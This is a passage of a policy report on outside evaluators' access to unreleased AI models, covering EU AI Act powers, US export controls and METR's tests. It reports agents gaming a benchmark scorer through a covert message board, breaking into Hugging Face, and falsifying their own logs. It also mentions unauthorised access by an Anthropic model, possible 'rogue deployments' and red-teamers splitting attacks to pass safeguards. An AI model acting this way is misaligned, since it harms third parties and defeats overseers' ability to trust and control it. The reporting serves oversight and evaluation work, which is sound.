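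The Commission can have outside experts do the testing on its behalf. It can find them through an open call or public procurement, or appoint them directly from its Scientific Panel. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members in June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and says most of them work in academia. The panel can also prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert about a risk, which takes a simple majority of members, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

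Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Experienced evaluators will often have had such contracts, since signing one has been the usual way to get early access. The regulation does not automatically disqualify them, so METR or Apollo could still qualify. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

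These experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish their findings. The public could know as little about a European evaluation as it does about CAISI's tests of American models.

### Enforcement so far

The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

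By then the AI Office had specific incidents to ask about. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

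All of these were demands for information. Nobody has reported the Commission ordering a company to open a model, appointing an expert to test one, or imposing a fine under these rules. Four months is not long, and the regulation on access took effect only on 10 August. But staffing may also slow the work. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety.

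The office seems to be preparing for deeper tests. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts to advise the office on embedded evaluations, in which testers work inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic.

The EU cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 in September, but no report suggests that the Commission used the AI Act to secure that access.

### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

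The Commission also wants companies to bring in testers themselves. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of rules that developers can use to show that they comply with the act. According to the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators assess a systemic-risk model unless the model is demonstrably about as safe as an existing one or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

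Both exceptions are sensible, but a company could apply either too broadly. Repeating every outside test for a minor update would waste evaluators' time. But the company itself compares the new model with the older one, and the new model may appear equally safe only because it recognises tests more often. A company might also offer evaluators a few days, a basic API and a strict confidentiality contract, then claim that it had tried when none accepted. How well the rules prevent this depends largely on whether the AI Office asks to see the terms offered.

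Evaluators who take part should get adequate access, which can include the model's activations, next-word probabilities and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Yet the Code's general standard is "appropriate" access, and it does not define this in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they match these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would call for grey-box access. White-box access might suit a model whose release depends on the test results. This would give both sides a common scale, but it is only a proposal. A developer could argue that a basic API is best practice because most of its competitors offer nothing more.

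The AI Office is also working out who should qualify as an evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators on expertise and independence, which the office discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July. Evaluators should be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the developer. A published score would make it harder for a company to choose an evaluator likely to favour it.

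The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI as signatories of the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers outside testing. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation, as Euronews (2025) reported. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list either. The act still binds non-signatories that offer models in the EU, but they have to show compliance in some other way and have not promised to follow the Code's terms on outside evaluators.

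### Before a model reaches the European market

Some duties begin before launch. A developer must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's entire life, so signatories cannot leave it until after release. The Commission can also keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the act.

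An order to open an unreleased model to testers would be harder to defend. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The access power covers only general-purpose models, so a developer could object that its unreleased model is not one. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts testing outside the act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

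The Commission could answer that the duty to notify would make little sense if models in development were entirely outside the act. It could add that a model already on sale in Europe remains covered when its developer runs further experiments on it. These are good arguments, but they don't clearly apply to a new model that has never left the developer's servers, where the wording favours the developer. A model that employees use every day to write the company's software is less obviously a research prototype. No court has ruled on where the exemption ends.

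Limited releases create another gap in the Commission's authority. Under the act, a company can place a model on the market without charging for it, so giving an unreleased model to a few European banks could bring it under that authority. Giving it only to American organisations, as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5.1, probably would not. If US officials limit a model's first users to Americans, the Commission may therefore have no authority over it until the restriction ends.

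### When Washington forbids what Brussels requires

Suppose an American company starts selling a model in Europe on 1 March. On 1 April the Commission decides to evaluate the model and requires the company to give a French official and a Brazilian professor access to the weights within 30 days. On 10 April the US Commerce Department sends the company an "is informed" letter, which says that it needs a licence before any foreign national can see those weights.

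If the company obeys the Commission without a licence, it risks civil and criminal penalties in the United States. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also require it to withdraw the model from Europe.

The company would first apply for the American licence and ask the Commission for more time. The regulation allows an extension if the company gives good reasons before the deadline and the delay would not harm the investigation. An extension solves the problem only if the US government eventually grants the licence. Flying the two testers to California would not help, because the deemed-export rules would apply there too. The Commission could appoint American citizens instead, since the regulation's independence criteria do not mention nationality,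 but they might still need a licence to pass detailed findings about the weights to European officials.

If the letter covers only the weights, the Commission could compromise by accepting API access, though it would lose the white-box tests it wanted. If the letter barred all foreign use, as the order against Fable 5 did in June, even API access would be illegal without a licence, and the company's European customers would lose the model too.

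The act has no exception for a company whose own government forbids the access, but the company could challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The act allows fines only for intentional or negligent failures and requires them to be proportionate, so a company that faced prosecution at home for granting access would have a respectable argument against a large fine.

An informal American request would give a company a much weaker defence, because a request like the one in September about British testers does not make it illegal to comply with European law. A company that refused the Commission simply to please US officials would be choosing to risk the fine.

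No conflict between a binding US order and a European one has become public. If one arose, an American company would probably obey the US order, because its executives could face prosecution in the United States. The Commission could at most remove the model from Europe, which would deprive European users of it without giving the Commission's testers access. Still, a formal European order would put the dispute on record and oblige the company to explain its refusal.

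### China's assessment before launch

China requires a government check before many AI services open to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Companies run many of the tests themselves, using a technical standard that lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, privacy violations and content that undermines state power. Officials can then test the service and demand explanations of its training data and algorithms.

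This gives the state a routine way to delay a launch, whereas the Commission can keep a model off the market only if the developer appears to have broken the act. Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot may say, so passing it is weak evidence that a model would be little help to hackers. Like the EU's act, the measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

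The measures give outside researchers very little. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the filing, but universities and independent evaluators get no right to test a model before launch or to see the results of tests that companies and officials have run.

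## Non-profit evaluators and university researchers

METR tested at least four of the main American models released between June and November 2026 before the public could use them. So the US government's growing influence over early access did not shut out the best-known non-profit evaluator. University groups are much harder to find among the testers. Export rules also threaten them more, because many of their students are foreign.

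### Who tested five models before release

Anthropic gave METR more to work with as the year went on. Before the launch of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) had API access and a little information from the company. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgement would require more time, tests and information.

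METR (2026) got 10 business days of API access to Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR relied mainly on this information and supplemented it with its own tests. This was efficient, since an outsider could hardly run 212 benchmarks in two weeks, but it meant that Anthropic supplied most of the evidence about its own product. From its few tests, METR also learned that the model was markedly better than earlier Claude models at speeding up the training of a small language model, but remained below expert level on open-ended research.

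METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release almost seven weeks later, on 9 November. A serious finding in September could still have changed the launch, but METR tested an early version, which Anthropic may have altered afterwards.

The table sets these tests beside others that the developers or testers have described, and adds GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

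| Model | Outside evaluator | Time before release | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | METR | Unknown | API; a little information from Anthropic | METR |
| Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Unknown in total; a little over two days on the final safeguards | Early versions of the model; final safeguards | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, ALICE | About 10 days; about 20 hours; unknown | Mostly an older model with similar safeguards | Anthropic |
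| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | Unknown | Contests for outside attackers, without API access | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | Deloitte | Unknown | Generally an earlier version without safeguards | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | Andon Labs | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | METR | Unknown | API; a version without the usual safety restrictions; full chain of thought | METR |
| GPT-5.6 | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI |
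| Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning; benchmark scores; questionnaire; interview | METR |
| Mythos 5.1 | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | About 74 hours; unknown; unknown | The public version, with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None, reportedly | None | Kelly |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Mythos 5.2 | METR | Unknown; findings dated 23 September | API; questionnaire; interview | METR |
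| Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI | Unknown | A pre-release version | UK AISI |
| Mythos 5.2 | Others | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Because "unknown" in the table does not mean "none", GPT-6.2 Astra may have had as many outside testers as GPT-5.6, and a tester with no recorded dates may have had weeks of access. The known access periods are short. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, half of what the EU's code of practice treats as suitable for most evaluations. No tester in the table clearly had access to a model's weights or activations.

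UK AISI's missing test of Mythos 5.1 is the only gap in the table with a reported link to the US government. The table lists Apollo as a tester only for GPT-5.6, but no source suggests that officials kept it from testing the other models. Anthropic may have preferred other testers, Apollo may have been busy, or Apollo may have tested another model without being publicly credited.

Several of the others named are companies, and Anthropic hired some of them to attack its safeguards. Their work is useful, but the developer decides much of what they do. Before the Mythos 5 launch, Anthropic gave such testers examples of tasks that it wanted its safeguards to block. Before the 5.1 launch, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible ways past the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was ordinary repair work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests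 that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ten sessions produced a working attack with help from a weaker model. Anthropic may well be right that the weaker model could have produced those attacks alone, but it was judging its own safeguards.

METR takes no payment, so it is freer than a hired tester to disagree with developers. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of the Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 tests before METR approved the final text.

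No university appears in the table. Some academics may have taken part as individuals, since Anthropic used outside panels of biologists and chemists whom it did not name. Universities also write tests that developers run themselves. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley led work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of attacks on real software, with colleagues at three other research institutions and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But researchers who write a benchmark learn only the scores that developers choose to publish.

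### What METR found inside OpenAI

In June METR warned about the limits of its work on GPT-5.6. The model cheated openly, and OpenAI caught it. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not show whether a later model cheated less or had only learned to avoid detection, because finding out takes deep access to a company's internal systems. A month later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, OpenAI gave METR access.

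METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how about 1,200 AI agents came to cooperate during a test called ExploitGym, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Each agent had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow the attack. On 8 July an agent with such a task noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used for downloads. It started a message board there by creating folders whose names were the messages. More than 50 agents joined within hours and soon worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which gave them the answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their logs and reject any flag obtained by cheating.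 Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive or alter the scorer. By 11 July about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written in July from OpenAI's first account, reported that the agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions. After investigating, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Protecting the answers better would have done little to prevent the break-in, since the agents could already produce them. Removing impossible tasks and telling agents truthfully how the scoring works might do more.

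METR also examined whether the logs were trustworthy, which matters to any developer that relies on them to supervise its agents. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small experiments that a reader could easily spot. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research investigator who summarised the work, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people rather than the scorer.

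The investigation improved because METR could return to OpenAI for more transcripts. The two METR staff members and Greenblatt first spent two days there with about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. To check how complete the set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

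A pre-release test would probably have missed all this, because testing agreements and partner lists that take effect as a launch approaches do not cover a model with no launch date. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

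### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI helped decide what the investigators could ask. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company requested the analysis and confined it to 7–13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

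The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They therefore couldn't repeat the episode with one condition changed, which is the usual way to find a cause. Because they had so much text to read in six days, they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied.

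OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. More troublingly, METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings.

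On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised these terms. One complained that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. Another agreed that the limits were surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return and see more. A third wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That reader is right about the terms, but partial access still let METR publish several unflattering findings, including evidence that agents falsified parts of their own logs.

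No official is known to have had any part in setting these limits. For METR in 2026, the developer remained the main gatekeeper.

### A laboratory with foreign students

A university laboratory could need permission from the government as well as the developer to study an unreleased model. Suppose a developer wants a group in Michigan to study the internals of one. The professor and one doctoral student are US citizens, a postdoctoral researcher is French with permanent residency in the United States, and two more doctoral students, from India and China, hold student visas. Suppose also that the Commerce Department has sent the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but covering only the weights, which no foreign national may see without a licence.

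US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even when it happens in Michigan, so the two visa holders, the Indian student and the Chinese student, have to wait. The professor, the American student and the French researcher can start at once. The developer or the university applies for approval to the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS. In such cases BIS asks about the student's background, the technology she would see, and the steps that would keep her from seeing anything else. It may approve the Indian student with conditions and refuse the Chinese one.

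Even if BIS approved both, the approvals could come too late for the project. The export regulations give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. If a licence arrived in the third month, the students would probably get access to a model that was already on sale or obsolete.

Meanwhile, the two students need separate accounts and cannot use the server that holds the weights. A colleague who shows them the weights on a screen may be making an unlicensed export. A student who might have made the work a thesis chapter cannot attend the meetings about it. Some universities, including Stanford, as a rule refuse research that excludes people by citizenship, so they might turn down the whole offer.

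After this experience, a professor who expects more offers of this kind would have a reason to recruit Americans for the most interesting projects, whatever the university's policy. Even a short licence requirement, like the 18-day one in June, could influence admissions after it ends.

A rule of this kind would fall hardest on white-box research, where academic groups have skills that few commercial testers offer.

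### What the research exclusions cover

Universities rely heavily on two exclusions in the Export Administration Regulations. One covers published information, meaning technology or software that anyone can obtain, for example from a library, a conference or a public website, and pass on without restriction. The other covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have not agreed to any secrecy for commercial or national security reasons.

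The exclusion for published information cannot cover an unreleased model, but it helps with open ones. The Chinese student in Michigan can download Kimi K3 and examine every part of it because its weights are public. An export control on American weights would push foreign students towards Chinese models, which might then become the subject of some of the best American research on how models work.

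The fundamental research exclusion covers technology that arises from research. Under a note in the regulations, it does not cover controlled technology released to researchers so that they can do the research. The Michigan group could therefore publish its findings about the model and discuss them with the two students, but it could not give the students the weights.

Secrecy agreements could take away even that protection. Researchers can let a sponsor check a draft for the sponsor's own confidential information without losing the exclusion, but if they let the sponsor block their conclusions, they have accepted a restriction on publishing and the work may no longer count as fundamental research. METR's contract for GPT-5.6 let OpenAI block some conclusions. A university that signed a similar contract might need a licence to show a foreign student its results, as well as the model.

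Developers could avoid part of this problem, and lose little, by limiting their review to a short list of secrets, such as the size of the model or the details of an unfixed weakness. METR and OpenAI already had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 findings for confidentiality and not for their conclusions. A university's lawyers would find that understanding much more useful if it were written into the contract.

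### Cryptography in the 1990s

American academics have fought an export control on software before. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper describing it. The government classed strong encryption as a munition at the time, and officials told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995.

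He argued that a program is a form of speech, so requiring a scientist to get the government's permission before publishing one is a prior restraint, which the US Constitution almost always forbids. A federal judge in California agreed. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority noted that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, and objected that the licensing rules gave officials wide discretion with too little court review.

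Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls by then, told him in 1997 that he could freely export a printed book chapter containing a program, but needed a licence to post the same program online. The distinction was hard to defend, because any foreigner with a copy of the book could type in the program. Junger lost in the trial court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Ohio, ruled that the First Amendment protects source code.

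By then the government had mostly given way. On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department published new rules that let people post publicly available encryption source code online without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Companies could sell most consumer encryption products abroad after a single technical review. The government had several reasons to retreat. American software firms were losing sales to foreign competitors, Congress was considering bills to loosen the controls, and strong encryption was already available around the world. The Bernstein ruling added to the pressure, though how much is unknown.

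Neither Junger, the professor, nor Bernstein, the student, won a final judgment against the controls. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel's decision in Bernstein's case so that more judges could hear it, but the government issued new rules before they did. The case ended in 2003. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the trial court without deciding whether the controls were lawful. Similarly, in June 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its order on Anthropic's models a week after a customer sued.

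The notice system of 2000 may be the most useful part of the precedent. Officials still learned what people were publishing and could look into anything that worried them, but researchers no longer had to wait for an answer.

### Where the likeness fails

Unlike Bernstein, who wanted to publish his own work, the Michigan group wants to examine something that belongs to a company. The First Amendment may stop the government from silencing researchers, but it gives them no right to enter a private laboratory. Even if a court struck down every export control on models, OpenAI could still refuse the group access.

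The free speech argument is also weaker for weights than for source code. Both appeals courts treated source code as expression because programmers read it and learn from it. People don't read a model's billions of weights to learn what an engineer thinks, so a judge could accept the whole Junger ruling and still treat weights as a machine part. But a rule that stopped the group from publishing papers on its results would be open to the same challenge as the rule against Snuffle.

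Companies' interests have changed too. In the 1990s, software firms and academics both wanted encryption to spread, and the firms had lobbyists to press for it. AI developers want to sell access to their models abroad, so they share an interest with foreign customers. They have much less interest in letting students examine the models' internals, and an export rule gives them a respectable excuse to refuse. The industry could easily win looser rules for API sales and leave academics facing the same controls on weights.

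Publishing a frontier model's weights is also more dangerous than publishing an encryption method. Cryptographers publish their methods so that others can search for mistakes, and years of public attack make the surviving schemes safer. Publishing a model's weights also helps researchers find its faults, but it lets anyone strip out the safeguards, and nobody can take the copies back. The government therefore has a better reason to control weights than it had to control Snuffle. That reason supports requiring secure access, but it does not justify restricting students by nationality when they never receive a copy.

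Finally, the courts were slow. Eight years passed between Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of his case. By comparison, the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, and three generations of Mythos 5 models appeared within five months. Snuffle was still worth publishing in 2000 because mathematics does not go out of date, but a study of an unreleased model loses most of its practical value once the model is released. Researchers who want early access therefore need a rule that is already in place.

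### Proposals for researcher access

The US government once supported wider access in principle. In March 2024 the *AI Accountability Policy Report* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended that federal agencies invest in the people and tools needed to examine AI systems. This included giving researchers, evaluators and regulators appropriate access to the systems and their components, with limits to protect privacy, security and intellectual property. The recommendation created no right of access and set no deadline. Two years later, another part of the department was using export law to cut off foreign researchers along with everyone else.

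Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made a less demanding proposal that month in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They want companies to promise that they won't sue researchers who test their models in good faith or close their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in support. The promise would place little burden on companies and would protect a doctoral student who breaks the usage rules to find a fault. But it applies to models the student can already use, so it does nothing to provide early access.

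Most current access programmes are for people who want to use a model rather than study it. Anthropic lets organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 if they work on cybersecurity or biomedical research. A university biologist could qualify for a version with looser safeguards, but a computer scientist's research into whether the model lies is not one of the two purposes Anthropic describes.

Remote access to a model's internals would suit that computer scientist better. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a research API through which outsiders could run deeper experiments while the weights stayed on the company's servers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project funded by the National Science Foundation, already works in much this way for large open models. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, and the project's computers run it inside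 the model and return the results. A frontier developer could copy this method. It would have to limit the data it returned, because enough internal data can reveal how a model works, but such limits are a more precise safeguard than screening researchers by nationality.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, offers one way to choose the researchers. It lets academics apply to a national regulator for access to data held by the largest platforms. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Once the regulator approves a request, the platform must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets. The AI Act has no similar process for universities, whose researchers can get access to a model only if the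 Commission appoints them as experts. Extending the platform rules to frontier models would give academics their own right to apply for access and let them choose what to study.

In July 2026, METR proposed that companies systematically record their agents' misconduct and investigate the worst cases for causes in training and use. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would ideally conduct these investigations, or at least review them. OpenAI's agreement with METR covered what the agents did and thought, as METR had proposed, but not how the behaviour arose. One LessWrong commenter wants a law to fill this gap by giving investigators the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and does not let airlines choose what period it examines.

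The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. If they keep that promise, METR will gain more from it than from any of these proposals in the near term. A university group will gain only if the companies count it as an evaluator and its foreign members can take part.

BIS could deal with the second condition by itself. It could publish an exception for university researchers who work on a developer's own servers and cannot copy the weights. Instead of requiring a licence, it could ask for notice of their names and nationalities, much as it did for encryption code in 2000. Officials could still object to a particular person within a few days, giving reasons. This would carry some risk because a student can remember and pass on what she sees. But the companies' own foreign engineers see far more every day, and the Commerce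 Department let those at Anthropic return to work on Mythos 5 within two weeks.

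## Comparing the cases: one government tester or several

The table compares seven measures that the US government took between 2024 and 2026 with the European Commission's power to demand access to a model.

| Case | Instrument | Who decided | Legal basis | Reasons published | Who gained or lost access | Duration | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary memoranda | CAISI and each developer | None needed | General purpose only | CAISI gained early access; no known losses | Since August 2024 | None; new terms by May 2026 |
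| Claude Mythos Preview | Private objection | White House officials | None cited | No | About 70 organisations had to wait | About five weeks | Anthropic added about 150 members on 2 June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department | Export control law | No; the letter named a risk without evidence | Every user lost access; more than 100 US organisations regained Mythos 5 first | 18 days | Withdrawal on 30 June 2026 |
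| GPT-5.6 | Request to OpenAI | White House officials | None cited | No | About 20 customers got in; everyone else waited | 13 days | Public release on 9 July 2026 |
| CAISI's reports on models | Reported instruction | Sean Cairncross and other officials | None cited | No | The public lost new reports | Under six weeks | Partial: reports resumed on Chinese models only |
| Trusted partners | Executive order and unpublished framework | Officials and developers together | Executive Order 14409; voluntary | No | Unnamed partners gain early access | Since August 2026 | None |
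| British testers | Request to OpenAI and Anthropic | ONCD | None cited | Only through an unnamed official | UK AISI lost early access | 17 days between press reports | Reported on 11 October 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Formal decision | European Commission | EU regulation | The developer must receive them | Nobody yet | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A developer can go to the EU's Court of Justice |

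Only the export order legally bound a company. It was the harshest of the American measures but also the easiest to challenge, because Legion LegalTech had a written order to take to a judge. The organisations that waited for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 had no such order.

The restrictions on particular models were short, but Chatham House considers the frequent reversals a problem in themselves, because they confuse markets and are bad for investors. They also make it hard for testers to plan. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts 17 days before UK AISI regained access, but the real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, so a 17-day delay could have used up its whole test period.

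CAISI, the office that employs the testers, made none of the decisions to restrict a model. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the export order and in the delay to GPT-5.6. Transformer attributes the order to a struggle for influence among David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Howard Lutnick. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. If this account is right, control over access became more concentrated in 2026, but in political offices with few technical staff. Giving CAISI more money would not by itself change that.

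Most of the measures restricted users. Only the September request targeted a tester, and no official is known to have asked a developer to exclude METR or any other American non-profit. Adding a user and adding a tester have different drawbacks and benefits, though officials have cited security to defend both kinds of restriction.

### Staff, money and expertise

CAISI has little money for the work it does. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund.

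The two published comparisons with Britain both imply that UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, though their ratios differ. Transformer gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding, with the loan counted in CAISI's total. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million.

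The US government's regular annual funding for CAISI, its main model-testing office, is only slightly larger than the budget of one charity, METR, the year before. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a web page of data on METR, gives an operating budget of around $8.2 million for 2025. Neither budget includes all the resources the testers can use, since METR gets free use of the companies' models and CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies.

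METR lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, not counting its leadership and policy teams. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer.

The three testers are good at different things. CAISI can use classified knowledge, and Transformer reports that many people credit it with some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and has recruited strong researchers although it pays less than private companies. It also works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so its findings can reach the people who defend British networks.

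METR specialises in whether people could lose control of AI agents, and it has had access to more companies' internal systems than its size would suggest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

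Access this deep takes a lot of staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October. If METR sent six people to each of the four companies in its study, it would need 24, almost as many as its whole technical staff. A government that wants several independent testers therefore has to consider who will pay for them, in addition to who will give them access.

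### A hypothetical calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an unreleased model has a serious flaw that any one tester would have a 40% chance of missing. If three testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or about 6%.

The result changes if the testers share their methods. Suppose all three use the same test questions and the same kind of access, and this method cannot reveal 35% of flaws, however many people apply it. Each tester also misses about 7.7% of the remaining flaws by chance. Each one still misses 40% of flaws overall, but the probability that all three miss a given flaw is now about 0.35, only slightly lower than the 0.40 for a single tester.

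Two testers with independent methods would both miss the flaw with probability 0.16, so they do much better than three who work alike. If one of them recruits a colleague who copies its methods, that probability falls only to about 0.14. A new tester's value depends mostly on how much its methods differ from those already in use.

Suppose each organisation with access to the model has a 2% chance of leaking it or letting someone misuse it. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak or misuse is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of organisations. This probability is 5.9% for three organisations and 33% for twenty, about the number of customers in the GPT-5.6 preview. It rises to 64% for fifty, about the size of Project Glasswing in April, and to 91% for the 120 that Anthropic wanted by the end of that month.

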